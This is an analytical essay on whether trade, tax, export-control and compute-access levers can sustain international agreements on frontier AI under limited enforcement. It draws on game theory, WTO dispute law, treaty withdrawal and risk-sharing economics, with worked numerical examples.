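# Can Trade or Tax Levers Sustain International Cooperation on Frontier AI under Limited Enforcement?

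## The levers and the problem they are meant to solve

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. In an international agreement on frontier AI, governments would promise each other to limit the size of companies' training runs, require models to pass certain safety tests, and let inspectors into their data centres to check. No such binding agreement exists between the leading AI powers. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, but the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to lead to comprehensive governance.

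Researchers have drafted several versions of the promises that states might make, most of which regulate compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, with inspectors monitoring chips to verify compliance. This is a pause agreement, one that stops or slows the advance of frontier capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes letting development continue above a compute threshold, subject to audits by a network of government safety institutes with authority to halt it.

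No outside authority can compel a state to keep an international agreement on frontier AI, whatever its terms. Economists call this limited enforcement. Other governments can still use levers to change how much a state gains by breaking the agreement. A lever is a tariff, tax, export control or control over compute that a government uses to change what another government or its firms find worthwhile.

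### Why a state might break an agreement it gains from

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the problem with two countries, each of which can pause its AI programme or advance it. In Gan's example, each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and gets half of the control if neither pulls ahead. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value to both countries is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

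Each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race, so each gains 1.5 from the agreement. But if one country advances in secret while its rival pauses, it takes all of the control and gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, while the rival gets 0.6. Each country could therefore gain a further 0.7 by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it.

The numbers are illustrative, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The problem comes from the order of the payoffs. As long as a successful breakout (resuming restricted development in breach of the agreement, often in secret) has a higher payoff than mutual restraint, the agreement is not self-enforcing, because a party that trusts the other to comply does better by cheating. A lever has to close the gap between these two payoffs, which is 0.7 in this example but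 may be different in reality.

### Joining and complying

Getting a state to join an agreement and getting a member to comply with it are separate problems, because the state weighs the agreement against a different alternative in each case.

In Gan's two-country game, joining looks like an easy choice because refusing to join starts the race. Joining yields 2.5, less the cost of monitoring, and the race yields 1.0. If the model were extended to many countries, one of them could stay out while the rest restrain themselves, and its outside option (what it can secure without joining) might be closer to 3.2 than to 1.0. This incentive to stay out is the reason that most drafts contain some reward for members or penalty for outsiders. Scher and colleagues would offer joining states security and access to AI infrastructure, and would use economic sanctions where those do not suffice. *Domestic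 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes to restrict outsiders' access to the most advanced chips. A group of states that shares benefits among its members and penalises outsiders in this way is called a club.

Penalties that work well against a country that refuses to sign can be less effective against a member that cheats. The member already has the benefits of membership, and perhaps a large stock of chips on its own soil. It may also break the agreement in secret, whereas a refusal to sign is visible to everyone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that shared export controls would be hard to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects that if members cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure, the great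 powers will face only minor material pressure to comply, and the main consequence of a violation will be damage to their reputation.

### Four families of lever

**Tariffs and import bans.** A tariff is a tax on imports, and an import ban stops them altogether. The importing firm pays the tariff to its own government, then recovers what it can by charging customers more or paying the foreign seller less. The split depends on who can most easily buy or sell elsewhere. The state that imposes a tariff therefore usually bears part of the cost. A tariff hurts the target only in proportion to what the target sells in that market, so the lever is useful mainly to large economies. A government can put a tariff into legal force quickly, but the damage builds more slowly, as orders lapse and exporters look for other buyers.

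The penalty also falls mostly on firms that have nothing to do with AI. Making general trade depend on a state's AI conduct is a form of linkage, and it works only if the target government cares enough about its exporters to restrain its AI developers. A narrower version would restrict trade in AI products alone. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others in which an international body certifies states, and a state keeps its certificate only if it restricts trade in AI products with uncertified states. Much of this trade consists of services that do not go through customs, so the restriction would have to be imposed through market rules, like the European Union's ban on non-compliant AI systems in its internal market.

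**Taxes on compute or AI income.** A government could tax each chip or hour of computing, or take a share of firms' profits from AI. Firms would pay the tax first, and their customers and shareholders would then share the burden. A state can tax its own developers and what foreign developers earn in its market, but not a laboratory in a rival's territory. If the rival government funds that laboratory, even a tax it has promised to levy does little, because the government would be paying itself. Taxes are also slow, because governments assess most of them after the income is earned. They seem better suited to funding payments between members than to responding to a sudden breach. This assessment is based on how taxes work in general, and evidence from an actual compute tax might change it.

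The other two families act on compute directly and depend on its concentrated supply chain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is governable because authorities can detect it, measure it and exclude people from it, and because very few firms produce it. Data and algorithms, by contrast, can be copied at almost no cost. When that paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC carries out about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chip fabrication. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and that TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the two. The Dutch firm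 ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Supply is tightest in packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of each in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production.

**Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment** forbid firms under a government's jurisdiction to sell certain goods abroad without a licence. The target loses future supply, and the seller loses a customer. The seller's loss can be large. China took 41 per cent of ASML's machines by number in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Only states that host a supplier can use the lever, and no single state hosts them all. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using data from around 2021, reports that American firms supplied 96 per cent of chip-design software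 and most of the machines that deposit thin films on a wafer, while two Japanese firms supplied 96 per cent of the tools that coat wafers for lithography. Controls also give the target's own industry an opening. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* reports that Chinese toolmakers benefited as foreign suppliers withdrew after the US-led restrictions.

How fast an export control works depends on where in the supply chain it falls. A ban on finished chips stops new deliveries at once but leaves every chip already in place. If a country's compute would otherwise double every six months, as Gan assumes, then after six months of a perfect ban it has half the compute it would have had, but still as much as when the ban began. A ban on chipmaking equipment works more slowly because existing factories keep running. A country that expects controls can also stockpile chips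 and components beforehand. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* finds that in the last quarter of 2024 about 38 per cent of high-bandwidth memory went to buyers outside the four big chip designers or remained unaccounted for, which is consistent with reports that Chinese companies stockpiled it before American controls.

**Conditional access to compute.** The supplier can also keep some control after the customer starts using the chips. The simplest case is cloud rental, where the customer never holds the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that whoever possesses a chip can exclude a user by disconnecting the chip from the network or the power supply. More ambitious schemes would build the condition into the chip, through a remote off-switch or an operating licence that needs renewal. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare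 include off-switches. Members might even jointly hold the keys to each other's data centres.

This is probably the fastest lever, since disconnection takes little time once someone has decided on it. The provider loses rental income, and the customer's hospitals and banks, as well as its AI developers, may lose services. Whoever holds the chips or the keys can impose it, as can the government with authority over them. It does not work against a state that runs its own chips in its own buildings, unless those chips carry a lock that the state cannot break. Such locks are not ready. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods notes that current chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key.

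### Risks that states can share and risks they cannot

Governments worry about AI partly because they could fall behind other countries. One country may gain the strategic lead or most of the income, and another may lose its industries. States can share these risks, at least in principle, because one side's loss comes with the other side's gain. An agreement could require the country that does well to pay the country that does badly, perhaps out of a tax on AI income. Such risk-sharing would probably be partial, because income is much easier to divide than military advantage. States could also share the risk of a serious accident in one country, since the countries it spares can help pay for the damage.

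A catastrophe that strikes everyone is different because nobody is left unharmed to compensate the rest, so states can only make it less likely. In Gan's example, most of the gain from cooperation comes from reducing this risk. Cutting it from 40 to 10 per cent is worth 0.9 of the 1.5 that each country gains, and lower development costs supply the remaining 0.6.

The common risk also partly deters a breakout, since a country that breaks out endangers itself. With Gan's figures, the extra danger lowers the value of a breakout by 0.5, which is too little to prevent it. If a lone breakout carried a 34 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 20, the payoff would fall to 2.5 and the temptation would disappear without any lever. (The 34 per cent is calculated from Gan's formula and does not appear in the paper.) The penalty an agreement needs therefore depends on how dangerous each government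 believes the technology to be, and deterring a government that doubts the danger takes a larger penalty.

### Three tests for a lever

The penalty must outweigh the gain from breach. Gan's game has no tariff, but one is easy to add. If other states would certainly discover a breakout and punish it, the penalty must lower the offender's payoff by at least 0.7. If the chance of this is one in two, the penalty must be at least 1.4, because the offender weighs the penalty by the probability of suffering it. An agreement with weak inspection therefore needs a larger tariff or embargo.

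The penalty must also take effect in time. The response window is the time between discovering a breakout and the breakout becoming decisive. In Gan's calibration, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the leader discovers the breakout after seven months, it has five left to choose a response and make it work. A cloud cut-off might take effect by then, but a tariff may only have begun to hurt, and a tax on annual profits may not yet be due. Chip levers have a second advantage because they can slow the breakout as well as punish it. But a state with stockpiled chips can still move quickly, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to figures Finke cites.

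Finally, the states that impose the penalty must be willing to bear its cost. By the time a breach occurs, the threat has failed to deter it, and carrying it out means more expensive imports or lost sales for the punishing state's own firms. Gan applies the same test to the threat to resume AI development. In the example, a country does resume because the strategic position it recovers is worth 1.2, while the added cost and risk come to 0.8. States need a comparable reason to impose a trade penalty, such as the wish to deter the next breach. Every state whose cooperation matters needs such a reason, since each would prefer to leave the penalty to the others. This requirement conflicts with the need for a large penalty. Control over frontier AI could be worth a great deal to a government, and a trade penalty large enough to outweigh it would probably be among the most expensive for other states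 to impose.

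## How enforcement between states differs from enforcing a domestic contract

Suppose a cloud company promises to rent 10,000 chips to a laboratory for a year, then rents them to a customer who offers more. The laboratory can sue, and the court will rule even if the company doesn't appear. If the judge finds a breach, the usual remedy is damages, meaning enough money to leave the laboratory as well off as if the company had kept its promise. If replacement chips cost the laboratory $5 million more, the company owes about $5 million. If it refuses to pay, court officers can freeze its bank accounts and sell its property, with police help if anyone resists. Where money would be a poor substitute for the promise, the judge can issue an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something, and can punish managers who ignore it. Few disputes get as far as seizure, because a firm that expects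 to lose usually settles, knowing that the court can force it to pay.

### The same steps between states

Suppose a government promises to keep training runs on its territory below a limit, then secretly allows a larger one. The other governments may have no court to go to, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The parties would therefore need to choose a court or tribunal when they draft the agreement. Evidence is also harder to get. In a domestic contract dispute, a judge can order a firm to hand over its records, whereas inspectors can see only what the agreement allows.

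A tribunal could still order the offending state to stop and pay for the damage, but it could not have the state's property seized as a domestic court can. International law protects most state property abroad, and no court officer can enter another country to disconnect a data centre. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) point out in *Outcasting* that the UN Charter also provided for a standing force, but no state has ever signed an agreement to supply the troops.

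Instead of seizure, the injured state may take a countermeasure, suspending one of its own obligations towards the offender. Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of a 1978 dispute over flights. A US airline flew passengers to London and moved them to a smaller plane for Paris. France considered this change of plane a breach of its air agreement with the United States, and sent a flight back to London without letting anyone off. The United States responded by requiring French airlines to file all their flight schedules. It lifted the order after both governments agreed to arbitration.

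A state needs no court's permission to take countermeasures, but they must be proportionate and must end when the offender complies. Similarly, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets an injured party suspend the treaty itself after a serious breach. In a pause agreement, suspension would mean resuming AI development, which is the threat Gan tests. Carrying it out would punish the offender by increasing a danger that everyone faces.

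### Enforcement by exclusion

Critics have long argued that international law is not really law because it has no police. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that these critics treat the modern state, whose own officials enforce its rules with physical force, as the only model of enforcement. Other legal systems have left enforcement to outsiders, or have relied on exclusion instead of force. Hathaway and Shapiro call this exclusion outcasting, or "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership".

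Medieval Iceland had courts but no king or police. When a court declared someone an outlaw, the law forbade everyone else to help him and, in the gravest cases, allowed anyone to kill him. Modern treaties mostly exclude violators without authorizing violence against them. Under the postal conventions, for instance, countries could stop exchanging mail with a state that obstructed their mail in transit.

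Hathaway and Shapiro argue that the right form of outcasting depends on what the agreement provides. The postal case is easy because members can withdraw mail delivery, a private benefit, from one country and keep it for the rest. A lower risk of catastrophe is a public benefit, so members cannot withdraw it from the offender alone. Human rights treaties have the same difficulty, since it would be absurd to answer torture with torture. In such cases, states have to withdraw something else, such as trade, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer allows. For frontier AI, the obvious candidates are trade and chips.

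Penalties of this kind cost the states that impose them, and one state's penalty is often too small to matter. One proposed remedy is to make participation compulsory, even for states that the breach did not directly harm. After the bombing of two airliners, the Security Council required every UN member to impose sanctions on Libya, which eventually surrendered the suspects. But compulsory sanctions need broad political agreement. The Council called for a voluntary arms embargo on South Africa in 1963 and made it compulsory only in 1977. The United States and China can each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves, so an AI agreement would need its own procedure for ordering penalties.

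A tribunal can check whether a government is accusing another state of a breach as a pretext for protection, since domestic industries that compete with imports welcome tariffs. Hathaway and Shapiro therefore favour a ruling before any penalty, and they count the delay as an advantage because it gives both sides time to calm down. During a breakout, the same delay would use up some of the time other states have to respond.

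Outcasting also works badly against two kinds of state. The first has little left to lose. Myanmar, for example, was already so isolated when the paper was written that other countries had few benefits to withdraw. The second kind, which includes the leading AI powers, contributes so much that excluding it hurts everyone else.

### The World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, runs the most developed system of this sort. A government that believes another has broken trade rules first requests consultations. If they fail, it can request a panel to rule on the complaint. If the defendant loses and keeps its policy, the complainant may ask the WTO for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the defendant's goods. The WTO imposes no penalty, and only governments that brought the complaint may retaliate.

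The WTO dispute process is slow. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) describes a complaint about extra US duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on most Brazilian products. The two governments held consultations on 25 September 2026. On 24 November the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel. A defendant can block only the first request, but the case had still not begun two months after the consultations. The same delay would use up two of the five months available in the earlier breakout example.

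A losing defendant can also block a ruling by appealing it. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments, arguing that the body exceeded its mandate. An appeal now goes "into the void", and the ruling never takes effect. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), governments have made 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year. At the November meeting, 132 WTO members proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States again refused.

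Members still use the system. They have brought 55 new cases since the paralysis began, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), and many losing governments choose not to appeal. In 2020, China, Brazil, the European Union and others set up a substitute that sends their appeals to arbitration, but the United States has not joined. A government can still get a binding ruling, but mainly against an opponent that is willing to accept one. An AI agreement that relied on WTO procedures would have the same weakness.

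### Retaliation as a price for breach

WTO rules limit retaliation to the harm that the complainant suffers. When Antigua won a case over US restrictions on internet gambling, the arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year, a small fraction of what it had asked for. Antigua bought 58 per cent of its imports from the United States, and Hathaway and Shapiro report that it had not used the right to retaliate when they wrote.

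Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes, in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the World Trade Organization* (2002), interpret the cap as a price for breach, which is how economists analyse contract damages. If the cloud company's new customer pays $8 million more, the company can pay the laboratory $5 million and keep $3 million, and nobody is worse off. A penalty above $8 million would prevent this useful breach. On their reading, the cap lets a government abandon a trade promise when keeping it would harm that government more than breaking it would harm its partners.

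Trade retaliation is only partly like contract damages, because it hurts the offender without fully compensating the victim. WTO rules also treat retaliation as temporary and compliance as the preferred outcome, which led the trade lawyer John Jackson to argue that a losing government has a duty to change its policy and cannot keep it by accepting retaliation. Such a duty would not change the capped retaliation that a government faces for ignoring a ruling, so it would strengthen deterrence only through any damage to the government's reputation.

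Could such a cap deter a breakout? In Gan's example it could, if a tribunal measured the harm in full. When one country breaks out, the other's payoff falls from 2.5 to 0.6. The harm is therefore 1.9, while the offender gains only 0.7. A penalty of 1.9 removes the temptation as long as the chance of suffering it is above about 37 per cent. (This calculation applies the WTO rule to Gan's figures and does not appear in the paper.)

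But a tribunal would struggle to measure the full harm of 1.9, of which 1.6 is the loss of strategic control and 0.3 is the higher risk of catastrophe. WTO arbitrators normally estimate lost trade, which includes neither. If they counted only the added risk, the cap on retaliation would be 0.3, and a state would still gain from breaking out. If they counted only harm that had already happened, the cap would be close to zero until the catastrophe, and the injured states might not survive it to retaliate.

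Two other features of the WTO system would weaken the penalty. Retaliation covers only harm that continues after the deadline for compliance, so a government faces no penalty for earlier harm. This is tolerable when the offence is a tariff, which the government can repeal. But a government that has trained a dangerous model may already have what it wanted by then, and others may have copied the model. Each complainant may also retaliate only for its own losses. If a breakout endangers every country but only three file complaints, the penalty excludes the harm to the rest.

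A cap based on past harm therefore looks unsuitable for irreversible breaches. Domestic courts use injunctions in such cases, and the nearest equivalent between states would be an off-switch on the offender's chips. Another option is to fix the penalty in the agreement, based on what a state could gain from a breakout and how likely inspectors are to detect it. UN sanctions show that international penalties need not be proportionate to past harm. Without a cap, though, governments would have more to gain from false accusations, and the tribunal's finding of a breach would matter more.

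### What trade law permits

A tariff aimed at one country usually breaks two WTO rules. Members must treat each other's goods alike, and each has promised not to raise its tariffs above certain levels. A government that wanted to use tariffs to punish a breach of an AI agreement would need an exception to these rules, unless it already had WTO permission to retaliate.

One set of exceptions to WTO rules covers public policy goals. In *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, Mavroidis and Tarr argue that the exceptions for protecting life and health and for conserving natural resources could let countries lawfully tax imports from states that refuse to join a climate agreement. In their reading of past rulings, the tariff must be reasonably related to the policy goal, and importing countries must accept different ways of achieving it. They acknowledge that the legal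 questions are unsettled. The exception for life and health might also cover AI safety, but the argument would be weaker for a tariff on textiles than for a ban on models that had failed safety tests. Changing the rules would take too long to help. Mavroidis and Tarr report that the two WTO amendments adopted so far each took about twenty years.

**The security exception** is broader. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows a member to take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must fall into one of a few categories, including supplies for the military and measures taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". Export controls on advanced chips fit the military category fairly well. A general tariff would probably have to rely on the emergency category, and discovering a secret breakout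 might qualify as an emergency.

Governments disagree about who decides whether national security justifies a trade restriction. The United States maintains that each WTO member judges its own security interests. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that panels may check whether an emergency exists. In 2022, other panels rejected the American security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, so the rulings are not binding. In practice, a large economy can therefore impose a tariff on security grounds and keep it.

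This makes AI penalties easier to impose but no better as deterrents. A penalty encourages a state to comply only if the state can avoid the penalty by complying. If governments also use the same exception to protect their steelmakers, a state may reasonably expect the tariffs whether or not it keeps its AI promises.

Duties on electronic transmissions matter because customers buy most AI services online. From 1998, WTO members regularly renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on these transmissions. PwC's *WTO electronic transmissions moratorium expires* counts cloud services, software downloads and e-books among them. The promise lapsed on 30 March 2026, when ministers meeting in Cameroon failed to extend it. The USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), which gives the American government's account, reports that 164 members supported an extension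 to the end of 2030 and that Brazil and Turkey blocked it. The Mail & Guardian describes a wider division, with developing countries worried about losing customs revenue. McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026) reports that a General Council meeting in October ended without a decision on the matter.

No promise among all WTO members now prevents a duty on access to a foreign AI model. However, 66 members with about 70 per cent of world trade have agreed to apply a separate agreement that bans such duties among themselves, according to PwC (2026). Its legal standing is in dispute, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). A participant would still need an exception to punish another with a duty on AI services, and other trade agreements may also prohibit the duty.

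The lapse therefore removes one legal obstacle to the lever but doesn't make it practical, because a government would still have to value the service and collect the duty from a foreign provider or its local customers. A domestic tax on digital services might be easier to run.

### Leaving lawfully

A firm usually has to pay to get out of a contract, whereas a state can often leave a treaty by giving notice and then owes nothing under it for what it does afterwards. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 2003. Many governments do not recognise that withdrawal as valid, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

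Withdrawal from a pause agreement could be as dangerous as a breach. In Gan's example, if a country leaves openly and its rival resumes development too, the resulting race carries a higher risk of catastrophe than a lone breakout. Both countries are then worse off than under the agreement, so neither should want to leave if it expects the other to respond at once. But a country may again be tempted to leave if it can use the notice period to buy chips, build data centres and start with a lead.

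The exit clause also weakens every penalty in the agreement. A member that faces a heavy tariff for breaking the rules and none for leaving will prefer to leave, if it can wait out the notice period. One answer is to apply the tariff to all non-members, so that a departing state faces it too. Governments may then be more reluctant to join.

Finke examines how an AI agreement might end, using eight past treaty regimes on arms and the environment. None defines when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly regulate how a single state can leave. Notice periods range from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, and several arms treaties require the departing state to cite "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests.

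Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A member could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke bases that figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, in case an outsider obtains enough chips to match the leading members. A longer notice period would leave members bound while the outsider caught up, but a short one gives the remaining members less time to respond to a departure.

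Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI, citing the relative success of the naval treaty and disputes over withdrawal from the two nuclear treaties. The naval treaty is weak support for this, because any party could end it on two years' notice after about 14 years, and Japan did. Even without the clause, the Vienna Convention sometimes allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change.

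### Governments can bind firms, but not themselves

Private companies develop most frontier AI, so an international agreement has to work at two levels. Governments make promises to each other, and each government must then make its own companies comply. It can do this through domestic law, by requiring a licence for large training runs, taxing compute, inspecting data centres, fining developers or seizing their chips. Some economic models of international lending have the same structure, with a government that can tax its citizens' repayments to foreigners but cannot commit itself to repay.

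Domestic licences and taxes help with breaches that a government does not want. If a company secretly exceeds the limit, its own government can stop it faster than a foreign tariff could, and the other members need only check that it does. But the same government can also waive the licence requirement or refund the tax, and foreign governments may be unable to tell whether a company escaped its regulators or had their permission. An agreement that penalises only deliberate breaches by governments would therefore encourage them to ignore breaches by companies. Making each government answerable for every large training run on its territory would remove the excuse that a company had escaped its regulators, though it would also punish some governments that tried to enforce the limit and failed.

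States can pressure a foreign company directly, for instance by banning its products or refusing it chips, but only if it depends on their markets or suppliers. Otherwise they have to pressure its government, which no court can force to act.

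## Economic models of risk-sharing without enforcement

Most economic research on governments that can bind their citizens but not themselves concerns foreign debt. *Competitive Equilibria With Limited Enforcement* (Kehoe and Perri, 2002) models two countries whose incomes rise and fall at different times. Both would gain if the country having a good year helped the one having a bad year. Citizens can arrange this by lending across the border, but either government can stop its citizens from repaying foreigners, and no court can overrule it.

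The model is relevant here because it gives an exact condition under which a promise between states holds without a court, and because its governments act through taxes. It does not include AI or military power.

### The enforcement constraint

Each country has many identical citizens, who know what their incomes will be in every future year, though Kehoe and Perri note that the results extend to random incomes. An extra dollar is worth more to citizens in a low-income year than in a high-income year, so they want to even out their consumption. They also care less about the future than the present. If the discount factor, β, is 0.5, a benefit next year counts half as much as the same benefit today.

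A country that leaves the arrangement lives on its own income from then on, which economists call autarky. Let c be its consumption under the agreement, y its own income and U the value it gets from consuming a given amount. The country stays only if

U(c₀) + βU(c₁) + β²U(c₂) + … ≥ U(y₀) + βU(y₁) + β²U(y₂) + …

where year 0 is the present. This is the enforcement constraint, and it must hold for both countries in every year. It is not enough that the agreement looked attractive when they signed it.

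Many agreements satisfy the constraint, including the one in which neither country shares anything. Kehoe and Perri look for the one that maximises a weighted sum of the two countries' welfare, which they call constrained efficient. In such an agreement, the countries' relative consumption stays the same as long as neither wants to leave. When one would otherwise leave, its share of total consumption rises just enough to keep it in, and stays there until the other country is tempted to leave.

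The country tempted to break a risk-sharing agreement is usually the one doing well, because it has to pay now for help it will need only later. An AI agreement built on the same principle would therefore be hardest to enforce against the leading state.

Narayana Kocherlakota's 1996 paper, *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, had already studied this kind of arrangement between two people with random incomes, in a model without markets or governments. In 2000, Fernando Alvarez and Urban Jermann showed that ordinary borrowing and lending can produce the same outcome if each borrower's debt is limited to the largest amount they would rather repay than default on. Nobody in their model chooses these limits, whereas Kehoe and Perri replace them with taxes that governments choose in their own interest.

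### A worked example

The following example applies Kehoe and Perri's constraint to invented numbers. Two countries' incomes alternate between 15 and 5. When one has 15 the other has 5, so the total is always 20. The value of consumption is its natural logarithm.

Under equal sharing, the rich country pays 5 and both consume 10. This lowers the rich country's utility by ln 15 − ln 10 = 0.405 this year. Next year it is poor and receives 5, which raises its utility by ln 10 − ln 5 = 0.693. It will pay if β × 0.693 is at least 0.405, so equal sharing holds if β is at least 0.585.

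Less patient countries may still sustain a smaller transfer. The first small unit a country pays lowers its utility by 1/15 in a good year, and the unit it receives in the following bad year raises its utility by 1/5. If β is one third or less, even this small transfer leaves the country that pays first worse off, so countries cannot sustain any sharing.

Suppose β is 0.5. The best agreement transfers as much as possible without making the rich country want to leave, so its consumption c in a good year must satisfy

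ln c + 0.5 ln(20 − c) = ln 15 + 0.5 ln 5.

Only two years appear because every later pair of years repeats the same comparison. One solution is c = 15, which means no sharing. The other is c = 11.51, so the rich country pays 3.49 and the poor one consumes 8.49.

| Discount factor | Consumption in a good year | Consumption in a bad year | Transfer | Implied tax on repayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
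| 0.333 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 89% |
| 0.4 | 13.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 46% |
| 0.55 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 21% |
| 0.585 or more | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0% |

A discount factor of 0.5 is very low for a single year. It would be more realistic if each "year" stood for about a decade, which would mean discounting the future by around 7 per cent a year.

At β = 0.5, a country in its good year gains nothing from staying in the agreement rather than leaving. The whole gain goes to the country in its bad year, and membership is worth as much to that country as 30 per cent more consumption in every year to come. Membership can therefore be very valuable on average and still give a country barely enough reason to stay in the years when it has to pay.

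### Taxes on repayment

The last column of the table comes from how Kehoe and Perri implement the agreement. Citizens lend and borrow freely, and each government taxes its own citizens' repayments to foreigners, then returns the revenue to its citizens in equal payments.

In the example with β = 0.5, citizens of the rich country lend 1.41. The borrowers promise to repay 3.82 after one year. Their government takes 46 per cent of this, or 1.75, and the lenders receive 2.08. The borrowers' country is by then the rich one, so its citizens also make new loans of 1.41. The new loans and the net repayments add up to the transfer of 3.49.

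The repayment tax discourages lending. Without it, citizens would go on lending until both countries consumed 10, and the government of whichever country was rich next would then prefer to default. Private lenders ignore this danger because a single loan is too small to affect what a government does. Debt limits would solve the same problem by restricting borrowers instead. If governments could commit to repay, the interest rate in the example would be 100 per cent. It falls to 47 per cent under debt limits, and borrowers would like more credit at that rate than the limits allow. With the tax, it rises to 171 per cent, which leaves lenders 47 per cent after tax.

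Kehoe and Perri use a game between the two governments to explain why a government that can take 46 per cent of repayments would not take all of them. Every year, each government sees all past tax rates and chooses its own, and citizens then decide how much to lend. Both governments follow the plan as long as neither has departed from it. If either departs, both tax repayments at 100 per cent from then on, and nobody lends again.

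This punishment is credible in the limited sense that a government gains nothing by letting its own citizens repay once it expects the other to block all repayments forever. Kehoe and Perri prove that the threat of reverting to autarky can sustain a set of taxes, prices and consumption levels if and only if citizens make their best choices given the taxes and the enforcement constraint holds for both countries in every year. Any constrained-efficient agreement can therefore arise as an equilibrium between self-interested governments while their citizens trade competitively.

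In this model, a 46 per cent tax keeps lending low enough that governments will later be willing to honour the debt, while a 100 per cent tax is itself the breach. In a revised version of the paper, Kehoe and Perri (2003) describe the government's choice directly as a decision to default on foreign debt. Governments keep their promises only because breaking them would mean losing future help. Without that loss, a government's best choice in a good year would be a 100 per cent tax. The model is therefore not evidence that taxes can enforce an AI agreement. It also has no punitive tariffs, since each government taxes only its own citizens.

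### How long exclusion must last

Kehoe and Perri make exclusion permanent, which is implausible for real governments, but in the example it doesn't need to be permanent. Suppose a country defaults in a good year, receives nothing in the following bad year, and is then allowed back. When it returns, it is rich again and, as shown above, no better off inside the agreement than outside, so permanent exclusion would add nothing to its punishment. With random incomes, the length of exclusion would matter more, because the next bad year might not come for a long time.

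However, the other country must refuse to help during that one bad year, and it may be tempted to give in. By then it is the rich one, and the offender can ask for only 2 that year instead of 3.49, with the old terms resuming afterwards. Both countries prefer this to permanent autarky. But if governments expect such a settlement, a country does better by defaulting. It consumes 15 and then 7, which it values more than the 11.51 and 8.49 it would get by complying.

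The agreement therefore depends on states refusing a settlement that would benefit both of them at the time. Kehoe and Perri's definition of equilibrium does not rule out this problem, because it requires only that neither government could do better by acting alone. The two could still gain by renegotiating together. After a breach of an AI agreement, a state that wanted to restore trade or chip sales would be similarly tempted to settle.

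### When life outside improves

A small improvement in the outside option can greatly reduce the transfers an agreement can sustain. Suppose a country that leaves the agreement can get a little help elsewhere, which raises its bad-year income outside by 4 per cent, from 5 to 5.2, while incomes inside are unchanged. With bad years coming one year in two and β at 0.5, the largest sustainable transfer falls by more than a quarter, from 3.49 to 2.56.

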